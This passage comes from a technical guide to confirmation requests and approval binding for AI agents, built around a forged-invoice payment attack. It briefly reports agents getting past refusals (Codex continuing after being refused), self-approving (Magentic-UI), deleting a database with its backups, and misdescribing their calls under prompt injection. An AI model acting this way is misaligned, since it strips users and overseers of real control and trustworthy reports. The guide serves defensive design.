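The better-informed groups also refused more of the harmless actions, with mistaken refusals rising from 8.3% with the short description to 14.2% with the fullest request. This rise could be chance, or it could mean that detail makes people warier of everything. The added detail is still worthwhile for a payment like Northfield's. With the invented numbers from the earlier expected-cost rule, moving from the first interface to the fourth reduces expected losses by about €30 and adds about €1.30 in costs from time and mistaken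 refusals.

The catch rates for all four interfaces are probably higher than they would be in real use. Half of the actions in the study were harmful, so participants had good reason to stay alert, while a real user may be asked to approve hundreds of harmless actions for each harmful one. The paper also doesn't report whether the researchers assigned people to interfaces at random, and they did not preregister the analysis. But even a tenth of the improvement would cover its cost on the Northfield invoice.

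Yan's experiment on overreach provides no evidence about wording, because all its participants saw the same action descriptions.

### What practitioners weigh

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people who use agents at work how they decide. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 about the patterns that came up. The questions about permission went to the 107 respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had.

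| Response to a request | Condition | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Access is read-only | 98.1% |
| | The environment is controlled or isolated | 82.2% |
| | The scope is clearly bounded | 81.3% |
| | They trust the tool or vendor | 57.0% |
| | Safeguards constrain risky actions | 55.1% |
| Less likely to grant | It would delete files | 69.2% |
| | It doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
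| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Full administrator rights | 56.1% |
| | Deletion | 23.4% |

Respondents chose from options the researchers had written and reported their own habits, so the table shows what people recognise as important when reminded of it. They may consider much less when pressed for time. The sample, drawn from professional contacts and online communities, may over-represent people with strong views on permissions. It also includes no ordinary consumers, who may not know what administrator rights are.

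Still, the answers are a reasonable guide to what a request should include. Most respondents care about how much this particular action would affect and whether it fits the task, and a tool's name can't show either, though it can show that an action is read-only or deletes something.

### The action and its target

The first line should describe what will happen in the world, such as "Pay €4,870 to an account you have never paid before", rather than what the software will do, such as "Run payments.transfer". The line has to make sense alone, because some people will read nothing else. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they skim requests and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. A vague first line can mislead people, as Android's permission headings misled many users about what apps could do.

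A literal description of the next step may not be enough. "Send report.csv to the auditor" is accurate but omits the fact that the file contains raw invoice rows. The consequence of sending the file depends on what the agent put in it several steps earlier, so the harness has to record where the file's contents came from.

The request should then state the exact target and the amount. About a third of respondents (31.8%) said they check which file a request names, so the name should be one they can recognise. For a customer number or database identifier, the request should show the name of the customer or database. The harness should look that name up in a trusted record, because the name on the invoice would be "Northfield Supplies" no matter who owned the account. It should also keep the original identifier available, since a user who phones Northfield will need to read out the full account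 number.

Groups and patterns need the same treatment. "sales-all" might be 12 colleagues or 200 customers, and "delete \*.log" might match three files or 3,000. Some interviewees were wary of wildcard commands. The request can replace the group name or pattern with a count and a few recognisable examples, and link to the complete list. This also gives the action a visible boundary, which 81.3% of respondents said made them more willing to agree.

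### What will change, and whether anyone can undo it

The clearest preview of an edit shows the old version beside the new one. Developers who inspect such comparisons seem to review some actions more closely, though the evidence is mixed. PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026), a software vendor's guide, recommends showing the current state of a record as well as the requested change. The advice is sensible but untested. In the Northfield request, the useful comparison is between the two account numbers. The account balance before and after the payment would also be accurate, but it would be the same whether or not the payment went to a thief.

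A preview of a deletion has no "after" state to show, so it has to describe what exists now. The number of records and the time of the last change would help most people tell an abandoned test database from a live one.

The preview should come from the actual state of the system. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a participant who was using the Magentic-UI agent to order a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. A preview built from the cart instead of the log would have exposed the mistake.

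A confirmation request should state on its own line whether the user can undo the action. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how an action can be rolled back. The support for this comes mainly from interviews. One interviewee, for example, relied on backups and on Git, which keeps earlier versions of files. The survey figures on deletion also support the recommendation, but people may dislike deletion for reasons other than its being hard to undo.

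A confirmation request should say how the user can undo the action and by when, as in "You can restore these files from the trash until 6 November." "This action may be irreversible" is too vague to help, and people will soon ignore it if it appears on every request. The harness should also check that the action won't destroy the means of recovery. The Cursor agent deleted the backups along with the database, so telling the user beforehand that backups existed would have been accurate but misleading.

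### The agent's reasons

People want to know why an agent proposes an action. For one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, the first question about a deletion request is "why do you want to delete this?" A reason can also reveal a misunderstanding. If an agent proposes deleting a folder because it is "unused", a user who opened the folder yesterday will know the agent is wrong.

The objection is that an explanation can persuade people without informing them. The agent writes fluently, and it will usually have a reason even when it is mistaken. It might write:

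> I've reviewed the invoice and updated Northfield's bank details so that your payment arrives on time.

This is reassuring, but most of it could have come from the forged invoice. The user learns that the agent is satisfied with the payment, which was already clear because the agent proposed it.

Research on AI answers gives the objection some support. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues watched people think aloud as they used AI answers, then ran a large controlled experiment. Explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, according to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Links to sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanations each reduced reliance on the incorrect answers.

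*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares two aids for people checking AI answers against a document. Compared with having only the document, people relied on the AI more when given model-written explanations and less when given passages retrieved from the document. Both aids made checking more efficient without making people less accurate. Explanations can therefore be useful, but a user who can't tell a good one from a bad one will benefit only when the agent is right.

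People can also take a sensible-looking process as evidence that the result is correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants who accepted an agent's wrong answer often justified doing so by pointing to the "reasonable" steps the agent had taken. The Northfield agent's steps look reasonable too. It found the invoice, read the account number and prepared the payment.

These studies mostly concern answers to questions. People may be more careful when the result is a payment, or less careful because they want to finish the task. But the difference between explanations and sources is useful in either case. The request should quote the user's instruction word for word, then name and link to the source of each important detail. For example, "The account number comes from a PDF attached to an email you received on 5 October" gives the user a source rather than a reason to approve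 the payment, and the user can open the email to check the sender's address.

If the agent's own reason would help, as it often does for a deletion, the harness can include it, labeled as the agent's, with a fact the user can check. For example, the request could read, "The assistant's reason: these files look like old build output. Last opened: yesterday." The date gives the user grounds to disagree. The label distinguishes the model's theory from the harness's measurement.

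*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that in the studies of sources, few people opened them. A source may help partly because it shows that checking is possible, but a forged invoice has a working link too. If the harness can detect that the sender's address is unfamiliar, that information belongs in the request itself.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several interventions that reduced over-reliance on AI without making people better at judging when to rely on it. A confirmation request could have the same effect if it made every action sound sinister. Its wording therefore has to avoid causing unwarranted alarm as well as unwarranted trust. For example, "account ending 7731, not paid before" is better than "suspicious account" unless the harness has evidence of fraud.

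### What is unusual and what nobody has checked

Whether a person approves an action often depends on whether it departs from the task or from past practice. In the survey, 63.6% of respondents said they check unexpected requests more carefully. They can only do this if they notice that a request is unexpected.

A confirmation request should compare the proposed action with past practice, such as the last six payments, and with the user's instruction. Comparing it with the instruction can reveal overreach even when the agent has permission to act. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others as well. The message "You asked for changes to the website project. This edits the billing project" would have made the problem obvious.

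Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' later studies offer some support for the second comparison. They gave 12 people three kinds of summary of an agent's completed work. People found the most errors with the summary based on the task's specification and the fewest with a flowchart of the process. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely improved. Those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right, so a list of requirements can apparently reassure people who haven't checked them.

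That is a reason for a confirmation request to show what remains unchecked. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that classifies a proposed action as allowed, violation or unknown. It returns "unknown" when its record of earlier events is incomplete, so that missing evidence doesn't count as a clean result. In tests on 120 harmful actions, it detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. A request that could show only a green tick or a red cross would have to use one of them for each of those six.

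The monitor's automatic gate blocked unknown cases, so agents completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks when the researchers withheld some of the records. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person instead and telling that person what evidence is missing. A person can find out things the harness can't, such as whether a supplier has moved to a new bank.

A statement of what the agent has not checked must be specific to be useful. "AI can make mistakes, please check" could appear on any request, so it doesn't identify what to check. "Not checked: whether the new account belongs to Northfield" identifies the question, and the next sentence of the request shows how to answer it. SPRUCE covers this under "Process" and "Unique knowledge".

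The request should also show when the account is the usual one ("same account as your last six payments"). If a line appears only when there is a problem, a missing line could mean either that the harness checked and found nothing or that it never checked.

### The choices, and no answer at all

The buttons should repeat the action, because they may be the only part someone reads closely. "Pay €4,870 to the account ending 7731" is harder to press by mistake than "Continue". SPRUCE also calls for a clear explanation of what each option will do.

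Refusals need more explanation than approvals. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with its work. The interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals. An agent can't tell from a plain "No" whether the user objects to the action itself or only to the proposed way of doing it. The Northfield request therefore has two refusals. "Don't pay this account" leaves the agent free to ask about paying the old one, while "Don't pay this invoice at all" means the agent should stop trying to get it paid.

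PromptQL recommends a third kind of response, in which the user sends the proposal back with a comment. This suits a draft email better than a payment. If the user writes "make it friendlier", the agent can revise the text and submit it as a new request.

SPRUCE includes a recommendation, usually to take the safer option. Including one in every request from an agent is harder to justify. If the harness always recommends refusal, users will learn to ignore it, and if the agent writes the recommendation, it will probably favour its own proposal. Recommending a check, such as ringing the supplier, avoids both problems. Hossain and colleagues' interface instead described the consequence and let the reviewer decide.

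The request must also state what happens if nobody answers. A high-stakes action should not run without an answer, because a user on a train without reception has not agreed to it. PromptQL advises treating unanswered requests as rejected after a set time, which also prevents someone from approving a stale request weeks later. But waiting has drawbacks too, so the Northfield request shows the invoice's due date beside its own deadline.

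### Ordering and layering

People may not read a request with eight fields. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the fullest request took a median of 33 seconds to answer, twice as long as the short description, and a standard workload score rose from 27.3 to 43.0. An extra 17 seconds is a short delay before an irreversible payment of €4,870, but over 200 prompts it adds up to almost an hour. In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip reviewing an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

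Microsoft's team had this problem with its own advice. The first version was 24 pages long, with 68 recommendations, and engineers had no time to read it, so the team cut it to a four-letter acronym.

Shortening a request is harder, because the detail someone cuts may be the one that matters. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, people using an agent with a long, repetitive log got a wrong result in 16 of 31 completed attempts. High-level summaries did not solve this, because they could hide mistakes in individual steps.

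A practical compromise is to put facts that could change the user's answer on the first screen and the material for verifying them behind links. The first screen should show the consequence, the target, any departure, whether the user can undo the action, and what remains unchecked. The links can lead to supporting material such as the full account numbers, the original email and the agent's log. Nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details", so users should have all the decisive facts without opening a link.

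The first screen should begin with the most unusual fact. For Northfield that is the new account, so the headline mentions the account and the next sentence names the supplier. If the supplier is correct but the invoice is ten times the usual size, the headline should lead with the amount. A template that always begins "Pay [amount] to [payee]" would work for the oversized invoice but not for Northfield.

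### Two shorter requests

Most requests can be much shorter than the Northfield one. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove an unused test database, and the agent picks the wrong one:

> Permanently delete "customers-live" and all three of its backups?
>
> You asked to remove an unused test database. This one holds 48,210 customer records, and your online shop last used it two minutes ago. Nobody can restore it afterwards.
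>
> [Keep the database] [Delete the database and its backups]
>
> If you don't answer, the database stays.

The request doesn't include a reason from the agent, because the two facts after the user's instruction are more useful than any reason the agent could give. The line about the shop would probably stop most people from confirming.

In the next example, the user has asked for a note to the sales team, and the agent has chosen a mailing list with a promising name:

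> Send "New price list" to 212 people, including 187 outside your company?
>
> You asked for a note to the sales team. The list "Sales contacts" also includes customers. The attached file, margins.xlsx, shows your profit on each product. You cannot unsend the email.
>
> [Don't send] [Send only to the 25 colleagues] [Send to all 212]
>
> If you don't answer, the email stays in your drafts.

The middle option matters because the user does want to send the email. With only "yes" and "no", a user in a hurry would have to choose between abandoning the task and revealing to 187 customers how much profit the company makes from them.

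### A test for generic wording

A developer can test a request by checking whether the same text would fit a different call. "Allow the assistant to use payments.transfer?" is generic because it fits every payment. "Pay €4,870 to Northfield Supplies?" is more specific, but it would still fit whether the money was going to Northfield's usual account or a thief's.

The developer should compare the confirmation request with one for a similar call that deserves the opposite answer. Checking only that the two texts differ is not enough, because a unique reference number on every request would make them differ without helping users decide. For example, the developer can take a payment that should be approved, change only the account number, and see whether the first screen changes in a way that a hurried person would notice. The same test can be done with a mailing list that gains 187 outsiders,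 or a report whose totals are replaced by raw invoice rows.

Some requests, such as one to run "python3 setup.py", will fail the test no matter how well the developer words them. Unless the harness can determine what the program does, it should run the program in a sandbox or refuse to run it.

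## Keeping the request true to the call that runs

A request can contain all the right fields and still mislead the user. It might name Northfield's usual account when the agent's call contains the new one. Or it might be accurate when the user approves it, but the call changes before the harness runs it. Developers can prevent false descriptions by controlling where the text comes from. To stop a changed call from running under an old approval, they need binding, which ties each approval to one exact call.

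### Model-written and generated descriptions

The simplest way to describe a call is to let the agent do it. The Northfield agent might write, "Paying Northfield's outstanding invoice, as you asked." Alternatively, fixed code can fill a template with the amount and account number from the call's arguments, producing "Pay €4,870 to the account ending 7731".

An agent's own description of a call reads better than one generated by fixed code, and it can draw on the whole conversation. But the model writes the description and the call separately, and nothing forces them to agree. The description may omit a detail or get one wrong, and untrusted material that the agent has read can distort both the description and the call. Fixed code always produces the same text for the same call and includes every argument the developer specified.

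Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, compared how approvers judged actions when they saw the agent's description and when they saw a card generated from the call. The approvers were fifteen language models from nine vendors, not people. They judged 23 harmful actions and 11 harmless ones in both forms.

| | Agent's description | Card generated from the call |
|---|---|---|
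| Harmful actions refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless actions refused | 0% | 16% |

In one case, a user asked an agent to send a report to their boss, and the agent's call also sent a blind copy to a stranger. The agent's description left out the copy. All 15 models approved the email when they read the description and refused it when they saw the card. Some harmful and harmless actions had identical descriptions, so no approver could have told them apart from the descriptions.

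Most of the mistaken refusals came from a flaw in the test. The researchers had used placeholders instead of real message texts, and 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless cards included a complaint about them. Without those 88, the rate of mistaken refusals would have been about 2%. The 98% figure doesn't predict how people would perform, because people get tired and skim. The problem with the agent's descriptions would also affect people, because they can't react to a missing fact either.

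A harness can show the agent's own explanation alongside the generated facts, but this could undo some of the benefit. Kodathala and colleagues also replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an injected action, with simulated approvers and an agent that misdescribed what it was doing. When the approver compared what it saw with the task, the harmful action succeeded 54% of the time with the agent's description and 3% with the card. When the approver was programmed to believe the agent's text whenever it was visible, the harmful action still succeeded 54% of the time with the card, but only 5% after the researchers removed that text.

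These results largely follow from how the researchers programmed the approvers. The 15 language models, by contrast, made almost the same decisions with or without the explanation. Nobody knows where people fall between the programmed approvers and the models, so it seems safest to put the agent's explanation below the generated facts, collapsed and labelled as the agent's.

Generated text can also be incomplete. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, identifies a payee by an ID, but its sample approval card shows the payee's name. Two payees with the same name can therefore look the same on the card. The earlier test for generic wording would catch this if the developer compared two such payees.

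### Look-ups and dry runs

If the code only repeats the arguments, the user can't tell from the request whether they are right, so the harness also has to check them against a source the agent didn't write.

For the Northfield payment, the best source is the bank that holds the new account. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer to check the payee's name against the account number before a transfer. A "no match" result would be a strong reason to stop, but a match would be weaker evidence because a thief can register a company with a similar name.

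*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes business software that looks up identifiers from the agent's descriptions. The agent writes "downtown branch" instead of a store's ID, and ordinary code finds the matching record. If two branches match, the tool returns both and the agent has to choose. The preview then shows the full name of the store that the code found.

In a comparison on 50 tasks, the agent used a made-up or wrong identifier in 14 with conventional tools and in two with the new ones. The new tools also differed in other ways, such as suggesting next steps after an error, so the look-ups may not account for the whole improvement. Pan and Hou also tested only one model on one company's system. Still, it makes sense to have a database find an ID, since a model can produce one that looks right but matches no record.

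A dry run goes further than a look-up. The tool works through the operation without making the change and reports what would happen. For a command to delete "*.log", it would list the 3,000 files that match. For the Northfield payment, the bank could return the fee and the arrival date without sending any money.

A dry run is reliable only if it uses the same code as the real operation. If a developer writes separate preview code and later changes how deletion works, the preview could list three files while the command deletes 3,000. Asking the model what a command would do is no substitute, because its answer is another description written by the model.

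Many tools can't do dry runs. In Pan and Hou's system, 40 of the 85 tools could change something, but only 25 offered a preview. An email service can show a draft and its recipients, but not what the recipients will do with the attachment. For a program that runs other code, the nearest equivalent to a dry run is a temporary layer like the one in YoloFS, which holds file changes until the user accepts them.

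### Binding an approval to one call

Even if the request for the Northfield payment is accurate and the user approves it, the call can change before it runs. The harness may run the call a second after the approval, but the user may have taken two days to answer. In that time, the call could have changed when the program restarted and reloaded its saved state, or when the agent proposed the call again.

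Kodathala and colleagues tested popular toolkits for building agents to see whether anything other than the approver could change a call after approval. Of the eight approval mechanisms for which they could measure this, three prevented such changes, one prevented them only partly, and four did not. LangGraph and Agno, for example, ran whatever arguments were in the saved state when the program resumed. OpenAI's Agents SDK rejected a resumed call if its arguments differed from the approved ones.

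The researchers tested the toolkits' documented features unmodified, and did not test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. An approval step built with one of the four weaker mechanisms does not cover the exact call unless the developer adds the missing checks.

A harness can bind an approval to a call in six steps:

1. Write the call in a fixed form. "4870", "4,870.00" and "€4870" mean the same amount, and two programs may list the arguments in different orders. The harness needs one way to write each value and one order for the fields.
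2. Compute a digest of that text. A digest is a short code that a standard formula, such as SHA-256, calculates from any amount of data. The same text always gives the same digest, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 digest.
3. Attach an expiry time and a single-use number, so that nobody can use the approval next month or use it twice.
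4. Show the request, and record the user's answer together with the digest, the expiry time and the single-use number.
5. Just before running the call, compute its digest again and compare it with the recorded one. Check also that the approval has not expired and that no earlier call has used it.
6. If everything matches, mark the approval as used and run the call. If anything differs, don't run it, and ask the user again.

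Getting the fixed form right takes some care. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, for example, writes decimal numbers the way Python does. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would give a different digest in a program that followed the usual standard. The mistake is inconvenient but safe, because the software refuses a valid call instead of accepting a changed one.

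#### One wrong digit

Suppose the user approves the Northfield payment, but the connection to the bank fails before the harness sends it. The agent proposes the transfer again, and this time the model gets one digit of the account number wrong. The account numbers and digests below are invented and shortened.

| | Approved call | New call |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | payments.transfer | payments.transfer |
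| Amount | EUR 4870.00 | EUR 4870.00 |
| Account | 3300 4182 7731 | 3300 4782 7731 |
| Shown on the first screen | account ending 7731 | account ending 7731 |
| Digest | 9c41…e07a | 2f86…b3d5 |

The wrong digit is in the middle of the number, so both calls would appear to the user as "account ending 7731". The digests differ, and the harness refuses to run the new call. It then asks again, and should point out the change:

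> The account number is not the one you approved. You approved 3300 4182 7731. The assistant now proposes 3300 4782 7731.

The check digits in a real European account number would catch this particular slip, but not a change to another valid account, which the digest would catch.

Without binding, the harness might record only that the user approved "the Northfield payment" or "payments.transfer". The new call would match either record, so the money would go to the wrong account with the user's apparent consent.

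Binding does not correct a mistake that was already in the request when the user approved it. If the user approves a payment to account 7731 and that account belongs to a thief, the digest ensures that the money goes to the thief.

#### Saving the call instead of comparing it

The agent doesn't have to propose the call again. In Pan and Hou's system, when a call needs approval, the software saves a complete copy with the tool name, the arguments, the records it looked up and the risk assessment. It sends the request to the approver and tells the agent that the action is pending, so the agent can do other work. After approval, the software loads the copy and runs it from where it stopped. After a refusal, it sends the agent the approver's reason.

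In this design, the model cannot miscopy the account number. The design also suits slow approvals, because the software can wait for days without keeping the agent running. Pan and Hou did not measure how much the saved copies contributed to their results, but the design is simple enough that a developer could reasonably adopt it without a trial.

A saved copy of the call needs protection from tampering. Google's agent toolkit rejected all five mismatched confirmations in the audit by Kodathala and colleagues, but any program that could write to its session store could still change the arguments. A harness can guard against this by keeping the copy out of the agent's reach and checking its digest before running it. The researchers' own system similarly runs the stored call, and if the agent submits different arguments under the same approval, it returns an error and runs nothing.

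If the user edits a call before approving it, the harness should save the edited version and compute a new digest, so that the approval applies to the edited call rather than the agent's original proposal.

#### When the call fails

Single-use approvals need a rule for approved calls that fail. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about what agents may do, treats the approval as used even if the tool reports an error. This is sensible for payments, because an error message doesn't prove that the payment failed. The bank may have sent the €4,870 and then lost the connection before replying.

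But asking the same question again will annoy the user, who may pay twice by answering it. A better solution is for the receiving service to detect repeated requests. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an article by a product manager, describes an assistant that files requests for access to company data. If the system saves a request but its reply gets lost, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

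Pan and Hou's tools recognize repeated calls by a key calculated from selected arguments. By default, a call with the same key within 24 hours returns the earlier result. The developer has to choose those arguments carefully. If the key for a payment contained only the amount and the account, the software would treat two genuine €50 invoices from one supplier on the same day as a single payment. Adding the invoice number to the key would distinguish them.

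### When the call is the same but the situation has changed

A digest can detect changes only in the data it was computed from. Suppose the user approves the Northfield payment on Wednesday, to go out on Friday. On Thursday, a colleague pays the same invoice by hand. Friday's call is identical to the approved one, so the digests match and the harness pays the invoice again.

The same problem arises whenever a call refers to something that can change between approval and execution, because the same arguments can then have a different effect. A user might approve an email to the list "Sales contacts" when it has 25 members, and the harness might send the email when the list has 212. A user might also approve "python3 setup.py" after reading the file, and the agent might then edit the file before the program runs.

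The harness can record the facts that the approval depended on and check them again before the call runs. It can store a digest of a file's contents, the members of a mailing list, or the version number of a database record. In the Northfield case, it would record that the invoice was unpaid.

Some of these facts concern people. In an example from Biometric Update, an employee asks for access to a customer's data, and a manager later approves it. Before granting access, the system checks that the employee still works with that customer and that the manager still has authority over the data. If the employee has moved to another team, the request goes back for review.

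Recording too many facts with an approval would cause needless questions. If the approval depended on the exact balance of the user's bank account, buying a coffee would cancel it. A reasonable rule is to record the facts that the request displayed and any others that could have changed the user's answer. The Northfield payment depends on whether the balance covers €4,870, which a small purchase would rarely change.

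When a fact has changed, the new request should begin with it, as in "Someone paid this invoice yesterday. Pay it again?" A user who sees the old request a second time will probably assume that the first answer didn't go through.

Even a check just before the call leaves a brief moment in which something can change. Only the receiving service can remove that moment, by checking and acting in one step. Many databases can do this. For example, the harness can send a request to delete a record only if it is still at version 41, and the database rejects the request if someone has edited the record since. Where a service has no such feature, a short expiry time still limits how much can change.

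### Precedents from signatures, payments and logins

Binding predates AI agents. Since the 1990s, digital signature researchers have used "what you see is what you sign" for the principle that a screen should show exactly what the signature covers. A digital signature proves that someone's key signed a particular file, but if the screen displayed a different file, the signer agreed to something else. The principle fails when whoever controls the screen benefits from a mismatch. This is a practical concern for agents, because the agent often writes the text in the chat window where the user approves its actions.

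#### Dynamic linking in EU payments

EU payment law makes this principle a requirement through *dynamic linking*, which ties the code that authorises an online payment to one amount and one payee. Under Article 5 of the EU's technical standards, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the payer must be made aware of both, the bank may accept the code only for the original amount and payee, and any change to either makes the code invalid.

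For the Northfield payment, this means that a code for €4,870 to one account can't authorise a payment to another. The rule doesn't require the bank to say that the account is new. It also assumes that the customer deals directly with the bank. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent puts a party the user can't fully trust between the user and the bank.

*Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, a question submitted to the European Banking Authority in 2019, asks whether it is enough for the code to cover "a meaningful part of the identifier" of the payee. For an agent's payments, developers should use the whole account number, because a code calculated from the last four digits would have accepted the wrong account in the example above.

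The EU is replacing its payment rules. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expected the new regulation to appear in the second half of 2026 and to bind banks from the first half of 2028. They expected new technical standards on customer authentication between those dates.

#### OAuth and the binding message

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to another without sharing a password. The user approves a request, and the service receives an access token, a piece of data that works somewhat like a key card. Traditionally, the request names a broad permission, such as "make payments". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) extends the standard so that a request can contain the details of one transaction. Its example is a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A" at a particular account number.

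The server that issues the token asks the user to consent to those details, and the service that receives the token has to enforce them. This is close to binding but looser, because the details limit what the token allows, and a later request can be for less than the user approved. Whether one request is "less" than another depends on the service, and Lodderstedt and colleagues say that no standard method exists for comparing them. The token in their example also lasts an hour, so a bank that wants each approval to cover one payment has to add that rule itself.

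Another standard moves the approval to a different device. In Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which the OpenID Foundation finalised in 2021, an application asks a login server to contact the user on their phone. The request can include a *binding message*, a short text that appears on both the phone and the original screen. If both show "NF-4870", the user can tell that the prompt on the phone belongs to the request on the computer.

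The binding message only helps the user match two screens and doesn't stop the application from changing the account number afterwards. To prevent this, a developer can put the full transaction details in the same CIBA request, which Lodderstedt and colleagues explicitly allow.

#### Cryptocurrency wallets

The owner of a cryptocurrency wallet approves each transaction by signing it with a private key, and usually nobody can reverse it. Many wallets used to display the transaction as a long string of letters and digits that owners signed without being able to read. With EIP-712, a standard proposed for the Ethereum network in 2017, the wallet instead signs named fields, such as the recipient and the amount, so that it can display them. The signature can also cover the network and the contract (a program on the network) that the message is meant for. The standard does not stop someone from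 using the same signature twice, so each application has to prevent that itself.

Even experts can sign the wrong transaction when the display is unreliable. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after tampering with the web page where staff reviewed transfers. The page showed a routine transfer, while the staff's signing devices received a different transaction in a form that was hard to read. The signatures were valid and covered exactly what the network carried out, so binding worked but did not prevent the theft.

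### Adoption for agents

Payment companies have gone furthest in applying these ideas to agents. In AP2, the user sees a shopping cart on a screen the agent doesn't control and signs the cart, typically with a key held in the device's hardware. The user can also sign limits in advance for purchases the agent will make alone. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, AP2 rejected every attempt to change the amount or payee of a payment after signing.

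Microsoft's toolkit binds approvals to actions of any kind. Its design, which the project accepted in June 2026, covers the whole action with a digest, accepts each approval only once, and doesn't count a language model's output as a person's approval. Kodathala and colleagues call it the strongest outside design they tested. The login company Auth0 combines CIBA with detailed OAuth requests for agents, so that a user can approve a single action on their phone. After approval, the agent's software gets a token but no signature from the user over the details.

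Other designs exist mainly on paper or as early software. *SUDP* keeps passwords and keys away from the agent. The agent proposes an operation, the user signs a digest of it, and a separate program that holds the key carries it out. Because the agent has no key, it also can't bypass the approval step. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an IETF Internet-Draft, proposes signed, single-use approvals for one exact action. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it has no standing as a standard. HARP, a small open project, follows much the same steps.

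Kodathala and colleagues examined ten general toolkits for building agents, and none produced a signed approval record that an outsider could check. Speed doesn't justify the omission. In the researchers' own system, holding a call took about 3.5 milliseconds and checking a signature about 3.4, not counting the network.

### Proving that a person answered

Even an exact match between the approved call and the call that runs gives little protection if the agent itself gave the approval, as Magentic-UI once did with its protections switched off. A signed-in session is enough for routine requests, according to Biometric Update, but riskier actions should require something the agent can't produce.

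A passkey is a good candidate. It is a private key that the user's phone, computer or security key keeps secret and uses only after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. When the user registers, the harness receives a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. To confirm a login, the harness sends a random number called a challenge, and the device signs it with the private key.

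For an approval, the harness can calculate the challenge from the call. Slightly simplified, the system built by Kodathala and colleagues computes:

> h = SHA-256(the call in its fixed form, with its expiry time)
>
> challenge = SHA-256(h, the approval's ID, a single-use number)

When the user touches the fingerprint reader, the device signs a value that depends on every digit of the account number. Anyone with the public key can later verify that this device approved this call. A six-digit code from an authenticator app would show only that someone had the code, and could be used to approve any payment.

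However, the device shows a fingerprint prompt instead of the challenge, so the user has to trust that the page behind the prompt describes the same call. Kodathala and colleagues analysed their design with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically. They proved that no call can run unless the user approved it, but the proof holds only if the page describes the call accurately, nobody else can register a passkey in the user's name, and the user decides from the generated facts and not the agent's explanation.

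For this reason, the agent shouldn't control the page. The harness can serve it directly to the user's phone, or send the user to a web address outside the chat. In their experiments, the researchers found no benefit from using a separate phone instead of a window on the same computer. Only three of 140 comparisons differed, and for an unrelated reason. However, they never simulated an attacker who controlled the computer's display, which is when a phone should help most. A phone therefore makes sense for large payments from a computer that runs an agent with wide access, but seems excessive for sending a calendar invitation.

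TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* argues for a physical security key that the user has to touch. Its author is a product manager at Yubico, which sells such keys. Unlike a passkey that syncs across a user's devices, the secret on a hardware key stays on that key, so a thief can't get it by breaking into an online account. The article goes too far in calling the key's signature evidence of "human intent", because the signature shows only that somebody who could unlock the key touched it.

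#### Approved is not understood

The most serious objection is that a signature shows what the user approved, but not that they understood it. Kodathala and colleagues accept this and claim only that their records prove which call the device signed.

Signed approvals could even make matters worse for users. TechRadar recommends them partly because a company can prove which employee authorised an action. If the Northfield payment turns out to be fraudulent, the company will have strong evidence against the employee who touched the key but no signature from the developer who wrote the request, even if that request said only "Allow the assistant to use payments.transfer?"

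Binding is still worth having, although the objection is right about the limits of proof. A user who phones Northfield, confirms the account number and then approves the payment has understood it as well as anyone could, but without binding the harness could still send the money somewhere else. Binding prevents this, but it doesn't improve a careless approval. In terms of the earlier expected-cost rule, it does not raise the chance that a person catches a bad payment.

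The record can at least be fairer to the user. Biometric Update recommends that it include what the user saw, which means storing the text of the request with the signature. An investigator could then check whether the screen showed that the Northfield account was new, and whether "not checked" appeared beside it. If both were missing, the approval would reflect a flaw in the request more than the user's judgment.

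## Message formats for the question and the answer

A harness that writes a confirmation request and shows it on its own screen can use any format its developer likes. If one program writes the question and another shows it to the user, the two need a shared format for the question and the answer. In the Northfield case, the bank's payment service has the records showing that the account is new, but the user is looking at the assistant, so the question and the answer have to pass between the two programs.

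Elicitation means asking a person for a structured answer during a task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) includes a format for it.

### Elicitation in the Model Context Protocol

The server, which offers the tool, sends the question. The client, the part of the harness that communicates with the server, displays it and returns the user's answer. The language model doesn't need to receive either message, so it can't reword the question or answer it for the user.

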